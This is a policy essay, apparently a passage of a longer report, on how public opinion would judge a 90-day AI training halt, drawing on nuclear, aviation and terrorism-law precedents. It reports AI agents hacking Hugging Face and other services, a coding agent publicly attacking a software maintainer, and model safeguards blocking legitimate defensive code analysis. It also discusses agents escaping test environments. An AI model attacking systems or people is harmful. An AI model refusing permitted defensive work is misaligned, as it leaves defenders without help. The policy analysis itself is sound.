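If an AI model caused harm during a halt on training, it would matter a great deal which model it was. A halt on training can't stop a model that companies finished before the halt began, so an attack by such a model would not show that the halt had failed. Many people would still judge the halt a failure because of outcome bias.

After a costly halt, people would not necessarily want less regulation. New harm would make them want more protection, as the terrorist attacks of late 2015 did. Support for repeating the halt might therefore fall while support for shutting down models already in use rises, so pollsters would need to ask about both.

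The industry would have a good argument if the halt had delayed defensive tools. During the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to use other companies' models to analyse the attacker's code, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defence from attack. It had to use an open Chinese model instead, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports. That episode involved safeguards, not a halt, but it shows how a precaution can hinder the people it should protect.

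#### A rival country gains

Support for slowing AI development is weakest when people think about falling behind other countries, as in the Politico poll. Trump raised the same concern about China when he refused to slow AI development. If a Chinese company released the world's best model during an emergency halt, opponents would immediately blame the halt.

Opponents of a pause could easily exaggerate its effect on the country's lead. Suppose the lead was nine months. If the country's developers made no progress for 90 days while the rival continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to about six months. It would shrink by less if researchers kept improving their methods while training stopped. A rival that overtook them in those 90 days must have been close already. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection similarly, arguing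 that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chips.

Nuclear testing is a partial precedent. By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a huge series of tests, and the United States followed two weeks later. Even so, in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the same three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Evidently, a halt that lets a rival gain an advantage doesn't make another halt impossible if a frightening near miss comes in between.

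#### The government extends the halt

Temporary halts often last longer than planned. The flu researchers who stopped their experiments in January 2012 intended to pause for 60 days but resumed after a year. An official deciding on day 90 whether to lift a halt on AI would face the same fear of blame that helped keep anti-terrorism laws in force.

People would probably resent a halt on AI training less than the loss of freedom in a pandemic lockdown, because a halt takes nothing away from most of them. Their opinions would more likely follow those of their political party.

 

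A long halt would hurt companies unequally, favoring whichever is ahead because the others would lose the chance to catch up. AIAIAI.FYI reports that White House adviser David Sacks has already called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Extending the halt would give both critics more reason to object.

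### How AI differs from the older cases

Companies control much of what the public learns about AI incidents. Everyone on Guadeloupe could see the volcano's ash, but people heard about the July attack only because Hugging Face and then OpenAI announced it. Almost a month later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which it did not name. Opinion may therefore shift when a company discloses an incident rather than when the danger grows. Late disclosure can itself cause resentment, as it did in Australia.

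A training halt would affect few people directly. Their chatbots would keep working, and they would miss only improvements they had never seen. This makes a popular backlash less likely than after a lockdown, but it also removes one of the routes to entrenchment, in which people live with a measure and find it easier than they feared. The argument would be left to companies, investors and politicians. That could change if the halt lowered share prices enough to reduce people's retirement savings.

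Most of the older cases had no equivalent to the competition between countries over AI. When people evacuated the towns on Guadeloupe, no rival gained by staying. Supporters of an AI halt have to answer doubts about whether the danger was real and whether someone else used the time to get ahead.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors or aircraft. Reactors run for decades, so the lessons of Three Mile Island still applied to operating plants many years later. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts the exhaustive investigation of air crashes with AI companies' habit of retraining a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. METR's study of the July attack is a partial exception. But even a good investigation may describe a model that its developer has replaced by the time the public forms an opinion.

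A successful halt might leave no evidence that it prevented harm, but a temporary halt is easier to assess than a permanent ban. Once it ends, developers can carry out the postponed training with better containment and look for the behaviour that officials feared. If they publish the result, the public and critics will have some evidence of whether the halt was worthwhile.

### Can better design prevent undeserved loyalty and undeserved anger?

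An *expiry date* makes a measure end unless someone renews it. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act with a six-month limit. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 although polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it.

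An expiry date can therefore end a popular measure or fail to end a questionable one. It is most likely to prevent entrenchment when renewal needs a real majority and the fear has faded, but 90 days is probably too short for the fear to fade. There is little evidence that expiry dates prevent backlash. People may tolerate a halt more easily if they know it will end, or they may fight it harder because they think they can stop its renewal.

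*Success criteria* are stronger in theory because they make it harder to redefine success afterwards. In an experiment published in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Participants tended to decide that whatever strengths the man had were the ones that mattered. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidates' gender. Nobody seems to have tested whether committing to criteria in advance also works when a whole country is judging a halt.

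*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies preset criteria to ten past incidents. The criteria call for escalation in the case of ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and for only an alert about a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. They exclude a military case as out of scope. This shows that people can apply such criteria to known cases, but not that a government would follow them in a crisis.

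OpenAI's experience gives a reason for doubt, because a criterion restrains people less if they can both interpret it and change it. OpenAI promised in its policy to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not answer when Platformer asked whether the models behind the July attack qualified. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company later acknowledged preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the critical threshold. It paused part of its training for two weeks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also began rewriting the rules. The new rules may well be better.

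The government could announce on the first day what would end the 90-day halt, such as outside testers trying and failing to get an agent out of each company's test environment. It could also say what would count as failure, such as no measurable improvement in containment by day 90. Neither criterion depends on whether another disaster happens. The government never explained its June order against Anthropic's models and gave the public no such criteria for it.

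Independent review has helped end at least one measure that officials wanted to keep. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could read classified files, reported that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the following year. The Snowden revelations had created the pressure for change, so the review was only part of the cause, but the board assessed the programme's usefulness, which the public could not have done alone.

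A review doesn't always reassure people. Support for nuclear power fell again around the time that the commission on Three Mile Island reported, though that drop may have been reasonable if the report contained bad news. Reviewers also need to be independent of the companies, which is Karpf's main concern. Amodei wants evaluators inside every developer, and some already work with Anthropic. They could see far more than outsiders, but critics will ask who pays them and who can remove them.

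*Publication of near misses* has its longest record in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976 the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. It has no power to punish pilots, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within ten days.

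People file more reports when they are protected from punishment. After Denmark introduced this protection for air traffic controllers in 2001, they filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The number of crashes this prevents is harder to establish, because airlines adopted better equipment and training in the same decades. The increase also doesn't show how published near misses affect public support, since few passengers read the reports.

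The experiments on near misses suggest that publishing reports of them could reassure people too much if a company describes each near miss as proof that its defences held. A steady flow of reports might also make near misses seem normal. A useful report would therefore say whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. AI companies may be less willing than pilots to report near misses, because a bad report can lower their share price even if no regulator punishes them.

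*Compensation* can make people more or less willing to accept a burden. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94% of Israelis surveyed by Moran Bodas and Kobi Peleg said they would isolate themselves if the state replaced their lost wages, but fewer than 57% said they would without that compensation. In Switzerland in 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people near a possible nuclear waste site whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the question included an offer of payment. Replacing lost wages seems fair, but paying people to accept a danger can look like a bribe.

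Most of the cost of a training halt would fall on AI companies, whose leaders most Americans distrust, so public payments to the companies could cause more anger than the halt itself. Help for smaller firms and workers who lost contracts might be easier to defend, as might a rule requiring whichever company trained the next leading model to share the gains with the others. The sharing rule would be close to Tan's remedy, and it would pay rivals to wait without using taxpayers' money.
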